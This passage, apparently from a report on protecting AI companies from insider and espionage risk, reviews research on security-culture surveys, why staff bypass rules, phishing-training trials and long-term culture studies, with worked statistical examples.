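In the most direct test of HAIS-Q against behavior, Parsons, Calic and colleagues (2017) had 112 students fill in the questionnaire and take part in a laboratory experiment on phishing. Students with higher scores did better in the experiment, so the answers bear some relation to behavior. But participants in a laboratory are not rushing to finish a release, and recognizing a deceptive email differs from turning down a friend who asks about work. The result therefore gives limited guidance on how researchers at an AI company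 would behave.

Neither the South African study nor this experiment tested whether scores predict later breaches. Such a test would be difficult because serious breaches are rare and companies may not notice or disclose them. Suppose a good culture halves a company's yearly chance of a serious breach, from 10% to 5% (invented figures). By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would have to follow about 435 companies with good cultures and as many with poor ones for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models.

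The quality of other questionnaires varies. *A systematic review of scales for measuring information security culture* identified 19 scales and assessed how rigorously they had been developed. The scales differed greatly in content and in face validity (whether the questions appear to address the subject). Scores from companies that used different questionnaires are therefore hard to compare.

HAIS-Q at least gives stable results, which makes it suitable for comparing one group before and after a change. In *A Reliable Measure of Information Security Awareness and the Identification of Bias in Responses*, McCormac, Calic and colleagues (2017) had 197 working Australians complete it twice, about four weeks apart, and found it reliable. They also tested three extra questions designed to catch people who answer to make themselves look good, but those were less reliable.

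Employees of an AI company have particular reasons to give flattering answers in a survey. Their employer may monitor them for insider risk, and a form that asks for department, job level and length of service can identify someone in a small team even without a name. Employees may worry less if an outside firm collects the answers and reports no results for groups below a minimum size. Questions that pose a dilemma, such as whether to miss a deadline or borrow a colleague's access, also help because they have no obviously virtuous answer.

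### Who answers, and what an average hides

People who ignore security emails will often ignore security surveys too. At the South African company, Da Veiga, Martins and Eloff invited 12,572 employees to take their survey, and about 38% responded. Two-thirds replied in one division, but fewer than a fifth did in the largest. As a result, a division with 15% of the staff supplied about a quarter of the answers. Because employees chose whether to respond, even a large number of answers doesn't show what the others think. The researchers considered the sample more than adequate because their formula required only 355 responses for a company of that size, but that formula assumes people are chosen at random.

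Averages create a separate problem. Suppose that 90 employees score 4.2 out of 5 and another ten score 2.2. The company's average is

(90 × 4.2 + 10 × 2.2) / 100 = 4.0,

which looks healthy. If the ten run the servers that hold the model weights, the company has a serious weakness that its average conceals. Self-selection can conceal it further. If only five of the ten reply, the average rises to about 4.1, and if none do, it rises to 4.2.

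The company should therefore look at survey results by team and by level of access, and treat a low response rate in a sensitive team as a warning. But people in a team of ten will doubt that their answers are anonymous if managers receive a separate report on the team. For a team that small, interviews by someone outside the chain of command may work better than a survey.

### Behavioral measures and how people game them

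Records of staff behavior avoid some of these weaknesses. An AI company already keeps many such records, which correspond to the work orders and outage times that the IAEA group proposed for nuclear plants. But staff can manipulate records too, especially when a manager turns a number into a target.

| Measure | Favorable reading | How people can game it | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of mistakes and suspicious contacts | A high number means that staff notice trouble and trust the company with it | Teams file trivial reports, or managers discourage reports to make a team look safe | Stage a few incidents and count the reports |
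| Unused access, such as permissions nobody has used for 90 days | A low share means that access matches present tasks | Staff open a file now and then to keep their rights | Ask a sample of staff which task requires each permission |
| Exceptions granted to a rule | A low number means that the rule fits the work | Managers allow exceptions informally, or loosen the rule | Compare approved exceptions with access logs |
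| Time to fix a known flaw | A short time means that teams give security work priority | Teams close cases without a repair, or leave the hard ones open | Retest closed flaws and list open ones by age |

Reports are the hardest to interpret because their number depends on both how many incidents occur and what share of them staff report. Suppose staff report 30 suspicious approaches in a year, plus eight of 20 that the company staged. If they report real approaches at the same rate, 40%, about 75 took place. The next year they report 36 real approaches and 12 of 20 staged ones, which implies that real approaches fell to about 60 even though reports rose. However, eight out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 64%, so the company needs more tests before it can trust such a trend. It should also warn staff that tests will take place, or they may resent the deception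 and report less.

The average time to fix flaws can be misleading if it leaves out flaws that are still open. If a team repairs nine flaws in two days each and leaves a tenth open for 200 days, its average for completed repairs is two days. Including the open flaw raises the average to about 22 days, and it rises every day the flaw stays open. A low number of exceptions to security rules is also ambiguous, because staff who find the approval process too slow may stop asking and break the rules without telling anyone.

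A company must also decide whether to reward staff for good security metrics. The IAEA group wanted incentives at nuclear plants to reflect safety as well as output, so that nobody would profit from cutting corners. An AI company faces the same temptation in the weeks before a release. But the group also warned against punishing people in ways that encourage them to conceal errors. A bonus for having few incidents would also encourage concealment, since the easiest way to earn it is to not report them. It is safer to reward work that people can't fake by staying silent, such as a report that led to a repair or a fix that passed a second test.

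## Surveys and interviews on why staff follow or bypass security rules

A company can see in its access logs that an engineer bypassed a rule, but it has to ask her to learn why. Researchers have asked employees of ordinary companies this question for many years. Most of the people they interviewed accepted the need for security but lost patience with particular rules.

### The compliance budget

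For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organizations about why they did or did not comply with security policies. The researchers concluded that employees weigh the burden of complying against what they expect to gain from it.

Each rule costs some effort. An employee will usually absorb one small cost even if the rule does nothing for her own work. But the costs add up over a week, and each new rule draws on patience that earlier ones have partly used. People comply only up to a certain point, according to Beautement and colleagues, and after that their compliance falls. The compliance budget is the limited effort they will spend before they reach that point. If *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the weekly costs of *n* rules and *B* is the budget, an employee follows all of them as long as

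*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *B*.

A researcher at an AI company that has introduced least privilege might make 12 access requests a week and lose 20 minutes on each finding the form, explaining why she needs the data and getting back to her work. That adds up to four hours, a tenth of a 40-hour week. If she is willing to spend three hours a week on security (an invented figure) and logins and training take half an hour, she has time for seven requests. She will be tempted to avoid the other five, perhaps by asking a colleague who already has access to send her the files.

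Those five may not be the least important, because she will probably skip the requests that annoy her most or seem pointless, and one of those may protect a valuable training method.

The company could shorten each request to five minutes, reducing the weekly total to one hour. It could also grant access for longer periods. If that halved the number of requests, she would save two hours, but an intruder who stole her account would have access to more systems. Or the company could drop an unrelated rule that protects little. Beautement and colleagues recommend this kind of economic reasoning so that employees spend their effort where compliance matters most.

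Seventeen interviews can reveal people's reasons, but they cannot establish the size of the budget or prove that employees keep a running total of effort. People may instead judge each rule separately and ignore the bad ones. A company could test this by scrapping a pointless rule. Compliance with unrelated rules should then improve if effort adds up, but stay the same if people judge each rule separately.

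### Shadow security in a multinational

*Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) documented what employees do when a security rule gets in their way. It analyzed 118 interviews, each about 50 minutes long, with American and British staff of one multinational. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 described active steps to protect it. But 47 said security measures had slowed their main work, and 53 said such measures had blocked it.

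| Obstacle | What staff did | Participants who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Access restrictions or filters blocked a task | Turned to practices the company had not approved | 43 |
| IT support responded slowly | Devised their own security solutions | 38 |
| Too many passwords to remember | Wrote them down and hid or protected the list | 37 |
| New access took too long to set up | Used a colleague's login | 13 |
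| The remote connection was slow | Kept working copies on their laptops | 12 |

One participant described a new team member who waited about four months for access and received it when he was about to leave. In the meantime he used his colleagues' logins, so the access logs would have recorded his activity as theirs. The slow procedure therefore also made the logs less reliable as records for investigating an insider.

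The interviewers did not ask about violations directly, so the numbers in the table count only people who brought up the subject. Participants also volunteered in response to a company newsletter and received the equivalent of $40, and people with complaints may have been keener to take part. The figures therefore do not reliably show how common each workaround was. Kirlappos's doctoral thesis, *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2016), extended the work to two large organizations, with 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses.

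Many workarounds included a precaution that staff had devised themselves. An employee who had no encrypted memory stick used an ordinary one and deleted the files afterwards. The researchers call these precautions shadow security. They think companies should study them to learn where the official rules fail and how much effort staff will put into being careful.

They also warn that employees often misjudge the risk. The deleted files might have been recoverable, and the stick could have gone missing before anyone deleted them. Employees at an AI company are likely to misjudge the risk more, since few researchers know how a foreign intelligence service works. A team that moves its notes to a private account because the approved tool is slow may sincerely believe that a password keeps the notes safe. The company should fix the approved tool before it closes the private account.

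Middle managers played a large part in these habits. Of the 118 participants, 57 said their teams worked out what security messages meant by talking among themselves or with their manager, and 29 said managers decided who got access to data. None of the three managers in the sample had received security training. One said the rules he gave his team were his own beliefs. In an AI company that divides research into compartments, team leaders will make many of the same decisions, and untrained leaders will make them differently across compartments.

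Some employees had first reported their concerns through official channels. Eight felt that the company ignored these concerns, and 13 others saw no attempt to improve anything. One had warned about a contractor's laptop that still held a director's files. Staff at OpenAI also reportedly warned of security lapses for years. Employees who can speak up without fear will still stop reporting problems if the company doesn't act on them.

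### What predicts compliance in questionnaires

Interviews reveal possible reasons why staff follow or bypass rules, and surveys can compare how strongly each reason correlates with compliance. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, 2019) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 95 empirical papers. The papers tested 401 variables that might explain why employees follow security policies, and their findings often contradicted one another.

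*Seeing the forest and the trees* (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2017), an earlier version, sorted 105 variables from 25 studies into 17 categories. The categories most strongly linked to compliance were employees' own attitudes, norms and beliefs, such as whether they think compliance is worthwhile and whether people around them expect it. Punishments and rewards had a relatively weak link. The weak result for rewards is a reason for caution about tying pay to security, as Microsoft has done for its executives.

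Punishment may work poorly because employees rarely expect it. If a bypass saves 20 minutes and the company catches one in 500, the penalty has to take more than 10,000 minutes of the employee's time, or about 167 hours, to outweigh the time saved. If the company catches one in ten, a penalty of just over 200 minutes is enough. Kirlappos and colleagues note that when most staff break some rule, a company would have to discipline more people than it can manage. An AI company that logs every access to its model weights can detect far more violations there than an ordinary office can. Sanctions could therefore still help protect the weights despite their weak average result, but that result is a good reason not to rely on them to control what staff say at dinner.

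Most of the studies behind such results measure what people intend to do. For instance, D'Arcy and Greene's *Security culture and the employment relationship as drivers of employees' security compliance* (2014) used online surveys to test whether security culture, job satisfaction and support from the employer strengthen employees' intention to comply. An employee who intends to request access properly may still borrow a login late at night before a deadline.

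Measuring intentions can also distort the ranking. "Following the policy is a good idea" and "I intend to follow the policy" are nearly the same statement, so someone who agrees with one will usually agree with the other. A question about the chance of punishment doesn't overlap with intention in this way. Attitudes would therefore rank somewhat above sanctions even if both had equal effects on behavior. The 2017 analysis also found higher compliance in studies of security policy in general than in studies of a specific policy, such as one on antivirus software, perhaps because people find it easier to endorse a policy in the abstract.

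### Leaders, trust and blame

Hu, Dinev and colleagues (2012), in *Managing Employee Compliance with Information Security Policies*, surveyed employees to test the role of top management in shaping attitudes and norms. They used the theory of planned behavior, in which people's intentions depend on their attitude to an action, what they think others expect of them, and whether they feel able to do it. Where top managers took part in security initiatives, employees scored higher on all three. Once the researchers accounted for these beliefs, the managers' participation had no separate link with employees' intentions.

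At an AI company, for example, staff who see the chief executive fill in the same access form as everyone else might learn that the rule is serious and that nobody will think less of them for following it. They might learn the opposite if an assistant gets him past the queue. Similarly, Knapp, Marshall and colleagues (2006), in *Information security*, linked low executive support to a culture less tolerant of good security practices and to weaker enforcement of existing policies.

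The best-known evidence on blame comes from software development. DORA, a research program at Google, surveyed more than 1,350 professionals for its *2022 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (2022), asking how firmly their teams had established 13 practices that prevent tampering with software while a company builds it. People in high-trust, low-blame cultures, which Westrum called generative, were 1.6 times as likely to report above-average adoption as those in low-trust, high-blame ones. Culture predicted adoption better than any technical factor. Only 45% of respondents said that one of the practices, review of every code change by two trusted people, was very or completely established. This practice resembles the two-person authorization that AI companies are introducing.

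DORA also asked about a second set of practices, drawn from NIST guidance, and people in generative cultures did not give more favorable answers about these. The researchers suspect that this was because the questions asked people to agree or disagree with statements, and many people tend to agree. They may be right, but there might have been no link with culture even without that tendency.

They examined more than a hundred relationships. At the usual 5% threshold, testing a hundred links that do not exist would produce about five false findings. DORA acknowledges this risk and tries to repeat its results each year. In 2022, one programming practice was associated with worse software delivery, after being associated with better delivery in every survey since 2014.

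Even a repeatable link would leave the direction open:

- Trust may lead to security practices, because engineers who do not fear blame report flaws and try new safeguards.
- Security practices may lead to trust, because automated checks catch mistakes before they embarrass anyone.
- Money, competent managers or low staff turnover may produce both.
- Contented employees may describe both their culture and their security too favorably.

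The surveys on leadership have the same weakness, since a chief executive may take part in security initiatives because the staff already care about them. To find out whether trust comes first, a researcher would have to change the level of trust in some teams and compare them with similar teams left alone. Low blame overlaps with psychological safety, the shared belief that one can admit a mistake or raise a concern without being punished. But DORA asked about culture in general, and an engineer who readily admits to a failed software update may still hide that she lost a laptop.

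In the same survey, 56% agreed that their company's security processes slowed development. One engineer, interviewed separately, said of the security team, "I avoid them usually." Even in a trusting culture, staff will put only limited effort into following security rules, a limit known as the compliance budget.

### Punishment, support and the recruited agent

Bypassing a rule to finish a task is a different problem from theft or sabotage, but some researchers think heavy enforcement makes both problems worse. Kirlappos and Sasse argue that most employees are trustworthy, and that treating them as untrustworthy raises costs, makes them feel untrusted and leaves security experts less able to detect violations.

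Moore, Perl and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University applied this idea to insider risk in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016). They studied perceived organizational support, which is how far employees believe their employer values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. They first rated three cases in which disgruntled insiders deliberately caused harm. All three insiders had felt poorly supported, but only two had lost interest in their jobs.

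The team then surveyed specialists who deal with insider threats, one from each organization, and received 23 usable replies. Each specialist estimated how supported employees felt and how often theft and sabotage involving computers occurred. Each additional point on the support scale was associated with about 1.04 points less misbehavior, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 2.71. The figure for perceived fairness was 0.35. Only 22% of the specialists answered every question, so the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Because the same person rated both support and misbehavior, a specialist who liked the employer may have rated it well on everything. Moore and colleagues called the work exploratory and did not generalize to other organizations.

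They also built a simulation of a firm with about 1,000 employees, of whom about 150 are disgruntled. If 0.2% of the disgruntled employees attack each year, the firm has 0.3 incidents a year, or six in twenty years. When the researchers made employees 50% slower to become dissatisfied and 50% quicker to recover, incidents fell by half. However, the simulation allows only disgruntled employees to attack, so reducing disgruntlement was bound to reduce attacks.

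An AI company also has to consider insiders whom the simulation leaves out. A contented researcher may sell a training method, pass it on out of loyalty to another country, or have taken the job on an intelligence service's instructions. Treating such people well does little to stop them, and their colleagues may not notice anything wrong. According to Moore and colleagues, two of the three insiders they studied kept fairly good relations with co-workers while betraying their organization and country, although the team itself rated one of those two below neutral on this point.

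Support prevents a smaller share of incidents once recruited agents are added to the simulation's figures. If they cause another 0.1 incidents a year (an invented number) and halving disgruntlement has no effect on them, the total falls from 0.4 to 0.25, a drop of 38% instead of 50%. If each of their thefts also does ten times as much damage as a disgruntled employee's incident, the expected damage falls by about 12%.

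Support may still make recruitment harder. OODA Loop's *Is Your Insider Threat Risk Management Program Ripe for Innovation* quotes a statement on Carnegie Mellon's research that stressed employees whose employer handles them badly can become "easy and willing targets" for foreign agents. Support probably helps most against extortion. An agent who threatens to expose an engineer's debts relies on her fear of how the company will react. If she expects the company to help, she has a reason to report the threat.

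*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, a later article from the Carnegie Mellon group, calls the research on supportive practices convincing enough for companies to adopt them now, as a complement to rules, monitoring and sanctions. It counts the 2016 survey as part of the evidence, although the survey's 23 secondhand estimates are weak evidence. Fair treatment also helps a company keep good staff, so the case for trying these practices does not depend on that survey alone.

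The article recommends pairing each control with a practice that makes it easier to accept. A company that punishes violations should offer a confidential way to complain, and one that monitors its staff should give them more say over their work. Investigators should look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. For example, if software flagged an engineer for downloading an unusual number of files at midnight, investigators would check whether her team had a deadline before questioning her. The company would still require two-person approval for the most sensitive files, however good its relationship with her.

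## Experiments on security awareness training

Most surveys measure only what people intend to do, so researchers also send employees fake attacks to see what they do. This method has produced the best evidence on security awareness programs, which use training, reminders and simulated attacks to change how staff behave. Most of the experiments concern phishing emails, which trick readers into opening an infected file or typing a password into a copy of a real login page.

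Many large employers use *embedded training*, in which the company emails its own staff a harmless imitation of an attack, and anyone who clicks sees a page that explains the mistake. Early studies of the method were encouraging, but many of them used volunteers who knew they were in a study and spent several minutes on the material, whereas employees at work have less patience for it.

### Three trials with control groups

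*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large logistics, finance and transport company for 15 months. Each employee received eight fake phishing emails. A random half saw a training page after falling for one, while the other half saw nothing. The trained half went on to click more often (3,593 times against 3,087). They also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, more often (2,730 times against 2,155).

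The researchers looked for an explanation in a questionnaire, which 151 employees completed. Of those who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had caught a real attack. So few answers can only suggest a cause. Staff could also close the page without reading it, so the trial did not test compulsory training.

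A trial at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, had a slightly better result. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analyzed fake phishing emails that 19,789 employees received over eight months in 2023. Four groups got different kinds of training after a click, and a control group got only an error page. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. After adjusting for the email and for earlier clicks, the researchers estimated that training reduced the odds of a click by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to about 14%).

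Whether employees fell for a simulated phishing email depended far more on the email than on their training. A fake notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked a phishing link at least once.

More than half of visits to the training page ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the sessions. People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who left one unfinished. Those who finished may already have been more careful, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished a page of plain text did no better than those who did not. However, the interactive exercises required an answer to every question and a smaller share of staff finished them, so those who did may have been unusually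 diligent.

The hospital system also required employees to take an annual course. Those who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory training at an American financial technology firm. Of 12,511 employees, about half watched lectures and took a quiz, and nearly all the rest did interactive exercises as well. A control group of 462 had no training until the study ended. Everyone then received one fake phishing email within three months. Neither kind of training had a significant effect on clicks (*p* = 0.450) or on reports to the security team (*p* = 0.417). Click rates again varied with the email, from 7% for those that were easy to recognize as phishing to 15% for those that were hard.

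The trial's control group was too small to support the claim in the paper's title. If 10% of untrained staff click, a control group of 462 gives only about a 22% chance of detecting a drop of 1.7 points, the size found at the hospital system. The result is therefore consistent with either a small benefit or none. The comparison between the two kinds of training is more reliable because each group had about 6,000 people. Interactive exercises had no significant advantage in that comparison.

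Some reports are more favorable to training. Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025) describes a study with more than 13,000 test emails in which unsafe clicks fell by about half within six months. But a company can also reduce clicks by sending test emails that are easier to recognize as phishing, so a decline is weak evidence that training worked unless an untrained group received the same emails.

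Companies often give extra training to employees who repeatedly click on fake phishing emails. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 19,341 university employees over 17 campaigns. Staff who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. The researchers estimate that the click and the training page after it account for 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points of this gap, and that the rest reflects lasting differences between people, such as their jobs or technical skill. The tendency to click again largely disappeared when the page explicitly asked people to report suspicious mail, but grew slightly when the page marked the warning signs in the email. The study did not assign training at random, and everyone who clicked saw a page, so it cannot separate the effect of the page from that of the click.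 It still gives companies a reason to protect repeat clickers with better software instead of repeating the same training.

### How quickly the lesson fades

*An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) measured how long people remember what they learn. Staff of a German land survey office attended a compulsory tutorial of three to four hours on phishing, passwords and general security. The study used answers from 409 of them, who sorted screenshots of ten phishing and ten genuine emails. They recognized 62% of the phishing emails before the tutorial and 80% immediately after it.

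A suspicious person could recognize every phishing email by condemning all twenty, so the researchers used a score that also counts false alarms:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

*H* is the share of phishing emails a person recognizes, *F* is the share of genuine emails the person wrongly calls phishing, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who flags 80% of phishing emails and 20% of genuine ones scores about 1.7, while someone who flags 80% of both scores zero.

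The average score rose from 1.11 before the tutorial to 2.13 right after it, then fell to 1.60 four months later, losing about half of the gain. At six and eight months, scores were no longer significantly better than before the tutorial. A small benefit may have remained undetected, because each test was taken by a different group of only 34 to 72 people. In a follow-up, *Phishing awareness and education*, Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues still found an improvement after five months.

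Of the reminders given at the six-month mark, an eight-minute video and a set of interactive examples raised scores, but a shortened text did not. Six months later, people who had received the video or the examples still did better than untrained staff, although only 17 from the video group and 12 from the examples group took that second test. The office decided to send everyone the video and the examples twice a year.

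Training helped the German employees, but recent training made no difference in the hospital system. The results may differ because the German employees knew they were looking for phishing, while the hospital staff were answering their mail. Training can teach people to recognize a fake email when they examine it, and reminders can keep them from forgetting how, but they may still not examine the next one that arrives.

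### The chance of at least one click

An attacker can write to many employees and needs only one to click, so the risk grows with the number of people, as it does with access to the weights. If each untrained employee has an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance of at least one click among 50 recipients is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. The table applies the 1.7-point reduction that Ho and colleagues found, then the larger effect of a warning banner in the trial by Lain and colleagues. The last row shows the click rate needed to bring the risk for 50 recipients down to 10%.

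| Situation | Click rate | Expected clicks among 50 people | Chance of at least one click among 50 | Chance among 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 5.0 | 99.5% | 41% |
| Embedded training | 8.3% | 4.2 | 98.7% | 35% |
| Warning banner | 3.6% | 1.8 | 84% | 17% |
| Rate needed for a 10% risk | 0.21% | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |

A drop from 5.0 to 4.2 would help a business that has to clean up after every click. But it would barely hinder a spy who needs only one account and can send another email next week. At the hospital system, 1.8% of recipients fell for even the least successful email, about nine times the rate in the last row.

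Limiting access reduces the risk more than training does here, since the risk is only 41% when five untrained people have access. A company can also make a click less harmful, for example by using hardware security keys. These small devices complete a login only on the genuine website, so an attacker who captures a password on a fake copy can't log in with that password alone. Ho and colleagues think such technical measures may be a better investment than training.

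### Warnings and staff reports

Lain and colleagues tested two other measures in the same trial. For some employees, the fake emails carried a banner warning that they looked suspicious. Employees without a banner clicked 3,964 times, and an equally large group with a short banner clicked 1,427 times. A longer banner that listed reasons for suspicion did not work significantly better. But the company put banners only on its test emails, so employees may have learned that a banner meant a test. In everyday use, banners also appear on harmless emails, and people may stop reading them.

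The company also added a button for reporting suspicious mail. Employees who used computers for general office work reported 22% of the fake emails they received. About 10% of all reports arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

Emailing many people raises an attacker's chance of getting a click, but also the chance that someone reports the email. If 50 office workers receive the same email and report it at these rates, the chance of at least one report is about 67% within five minutes and about 97% within half an hour. The security team can then delete the email from other inboxes and check the accounts of anyone who clicked. However, Rozema and Davis compared report and click times for each email in each training group and found that a report came before any click in only 36% to 55% of cases.

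Reports from more than 21,000 employees did not overwhelm the IT department, because software sorted them first and left about 1.5 a day for people to handle. Reporting did not decline over the 15 months, and in the last five months the reports led the researchers to 252 real phishing campaigns. Employees who were told they had correctly spotted a phishing email went on to report more, but this comparison was not fully random because only people who had already reported one could be told this.

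All of these fake emails imitated mass mailings, but an attacker may instead send a single message to a single researcher at an AI company. No colleague can then report it, and at the reporting rate above, the chance that the researcher will is 22%. People are also slow to report their own mistakes. Among employees without training who took a dangerous action, only 6% reported the email immediately. Some had not noticed anything wrong, and others may have been embarrassed. A company can address the embarrassment by thanking people who admit mistakes.

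### Counterintelligence training at AI companies

AI companies now warn about more than phishing. OpenAI also gives training in counterintelligence, which is work to detect and frustrate spying, including attempts to recruit staff. An October 2026 Wall Street Journal story, carried by Mint, describes the training and relies largely on people familiar with the sessions. Besides eavesdroppers in cafes, the training covers a scenario in which a spy with a child befriends an OpenAI employee at a San Francisco playground, returns regularly, and works questions about the employee's job into the small talk.

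Some sessions also cover seduction. Trainers tell of an American diplomat in Russia who turned away a blond woman sent to his hotel room with champagne, after which the spies tried a red-haired woman and then a young man. Other instructions are more mundane:

- Wear nothing with the OpenAI logo outside the office.
- Put a privacy filter on the screen when working on public transport.
- Wipe whiteboards after use, in case someone on the kitchen or cleaning staff is working for an outsider.

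OpenAI often reminds employees of these precautions, including in its company chat. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings, according to the same story, which gives no details.

The Journal's account describes what OpenAI tells its staff but gives no evidence that it changes their behavior. The phishing trials are a poor guide to whether training helps employees resist recruitment by spies. An employee decides about an email in seconds, while a spy who befriends her at a playground does so over weeks, which gives her time to remember the training and ask a colleague. But she may receive a fake phishing email every month and never meet a spy, so she gets no practice at recognizing recruitment. If knowledge of phishing fades within about half a year, knowledge of recruitment could fade too, which is a reason for OpenAI to remind staff often.

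False alarms are a bigger problem with people than with emails. Suppose that 1% of the strangers who ask an engineer about her work are agents, and that after training she suspects 80% of the agents and 20% of everyone else (invented figures). Out of 1,000 strangers, she would suspect eight agents and 198 innocent people, so only about one suspect in 26 would be an agent. The company should therefore ask for a brief, confidential note about what happened, and tell staff that a report is not an accusation. It also needs someone to compare these notes, because the same stranger may have approached several employees who don't know each other.

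Training employees to be wary of strangers also does not protect a company from agents who already work there. A former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher quoted in NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* is 90% certain that spies have infiltrated the big AI laboratories. The article gives no basis for that number, but this training cannot rule out the possibility.

A company could test parts of this training, though it could not decently stage a seduction to test that part. It could count unwiped whiteboards each evening on floors that had the session and floors that had not. To test the part on recruitment, it could train half its staff first and then send both halves messages from a fictitious consultant who offers money for a chat about their work. It would need about 300 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who report the message. A firm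 with thousands of employees can manage that.

### Training as a way to set norms

Defenders of awareness training argue that clicks are the wrong measure. They say training teaches newcomers that security is part of the job and prompts them to report what they see. This could matter in a company where most employees are new. The hospital system in the trial by Ho and colleagues has not given up on training either. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), it receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Even if its defenses worked 99.9% of the time, roughly 15,000 malicious emails could still get through, and only employees could stop those.

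The trials offer limited support for the claim about reporting. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting. An early poster by Rozema and Davis, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), reported that interactive training raised reporting by 37%, but the larger trial found no significant effect. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking a fake email and seeing the page that followed raised the chance of reporting the next one by only 0.8 percentage points. None of these studies measured norms, so that part of the defense remains untested.

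Reminders may explain much of any benefit from training. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later trial by Lain's group, found that trained employees did no better than employees who only received emails warning them of consequences if they failed another test. But such warnings give employees a reason to hide a click. A reminder can instead show employees where the reporting button is and describe an attack that a colleague's report stopped.

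Training also takes time, and fake attacks can annoy employees. A three-hour course for 4,000 employees takes 12,000 working hours, or about six years of one person's work, while an eight-minute video twice a year takes about 1,070 hours. The company that worked with Lain and colleagues had planned a ninth email, which imitated a fraudulent request from the chief executive, but canceled it after it confused staff. Many employers must provide some training because regulations such as the American health privacy law HIPAA require it. They can keep it short and use the time they save to answer reports.

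## Studies that followed security culture over years

Phishing trials measure one habit over months, but a company moving away from an open engineering culture has to change many habits, which may take years. Researchers must study the same organization repeatedly to observe that change, and few have done so.

### Four surveys at one financial firm

Da Veiga and Martins (2015), in *Improving the information security culture through monitoring and implementation actions*, followed an international financial firm with offices in twelve countries. Employees filled in the Information Security Culture Assessment in 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2013. The assessment's 44 statements about culture stayed the same so that the firm could compare results across the years.

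After each survey, the firm's head of information security received a list of weak points for each country and business unit. The firm responded mainly with training focused on those points. The share of respondents who had received security training rose from 24% in 2006 to 73% in 2013. The firm also used the results to update its policies and to send internal auditors to high-risk units, such as those where employees shared passwords.

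| Average score (out of 5) for statements on | 2006 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting information | 4.10 | 4.17 | 4.22 | 4.30 |
| Security policies | 3.93 | 4.07 | 4.08 | 4.15 |
| Security leadership | 3.79 | 3.89 | 3.88 | 4.03 |
| Trust | 3.73 | 3.87 | 3.88 | 3.95 |
| Security management | 3.84 | 3.88 | 4.14 | 3.96 |

Across all eight topics in the survey, the average rose from 3.89 to 4.10, and the share of favorable answers rose from 75.7% to 83.6%. About half of the gain came in the first year. Most topics hardly changed between 2007 and 2010, but security management rose sharply and then lost about two-thirds of its gain by 2013.

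The share of respondents who knew of colleagues who shared passwords fell from 20.6% in 2006 to 13.5% in 2013. More respondents knew of a recent security incident in their part of the business, perhaps because more of them could recognize one. The researchers did not compare the scores with the firm's incident records, which they left to future work.

The researchers credit training with much of the improvement. Trained employees averaged 4.09 in 2006 and 4.15 in 2013, while untrained employees averaged 3.83 and 3.96. If training caused the gap between the groups, training about half the staff would have raised the firm's average by 0.09 to 0.13 points, or roughly half the total gain. But careful people may be more willing to attend training, and training may teach people which answers the company wants to hear. The untrained group improved by 0.13 points, about twice as much as the trained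 group, so something other than attendance probably raised scores too.

At the one firm Da Veiga and Martins studied, employees' attitudes to security seem to have improved over seven years of repeated surveys and training. The gain was about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, and nobody knows whether it prevented any thefts. Da Veiga and Martins consider the assessment "proven to be effective", which is too strong a conclusion from one firm with no comparison group.

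### Initiatives in Australia and the wider literature

Other companies tried more than training. Alshaikh (2020), in *Developing cybersecurity culture to influence employee behavior*, describes five initiatives at three Australian organizations:

- They chose a few key security behaviors.
- They set up a network of security champions, employees who promote security within their own teams.
- They gave the security team a brand.
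- They built a central "hub" for security.
- They timed awareness activities to match campaigns inside and outside the organization.

Alshaikh concludes that these initiatives took the organizations beyond minimal compliance to a functional security culture. All three organizations adopted every initiative, so comparing them cannot show which ones mattered. A company could still reasonably start with the first, because a short list of behaviors gives it something to count before and after later changes. *From awareness to influence* (Alshaikh and Adamson, 2021) draws on the Australian telecommunications company Telstra to make the related argument that security programs must try to influence what employees do as well as inform them.

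*Developing a cyber security culture* (Uchendu, Nurse and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 58 papers published between 2010 and 2020. The papers most often recommended support from top management (34 papers), followed by security policy (27) and awareness (24). These counts show what researchers consider important, but repetition does not make a recommendation more reliable. Although 37 of the papers discussed ways to build or maintain a security culture, the review found that few had tested their approach in a real organization, and fewer still over a long period. It cited the eight-year project at the financial firm as an example of the research the field needs.

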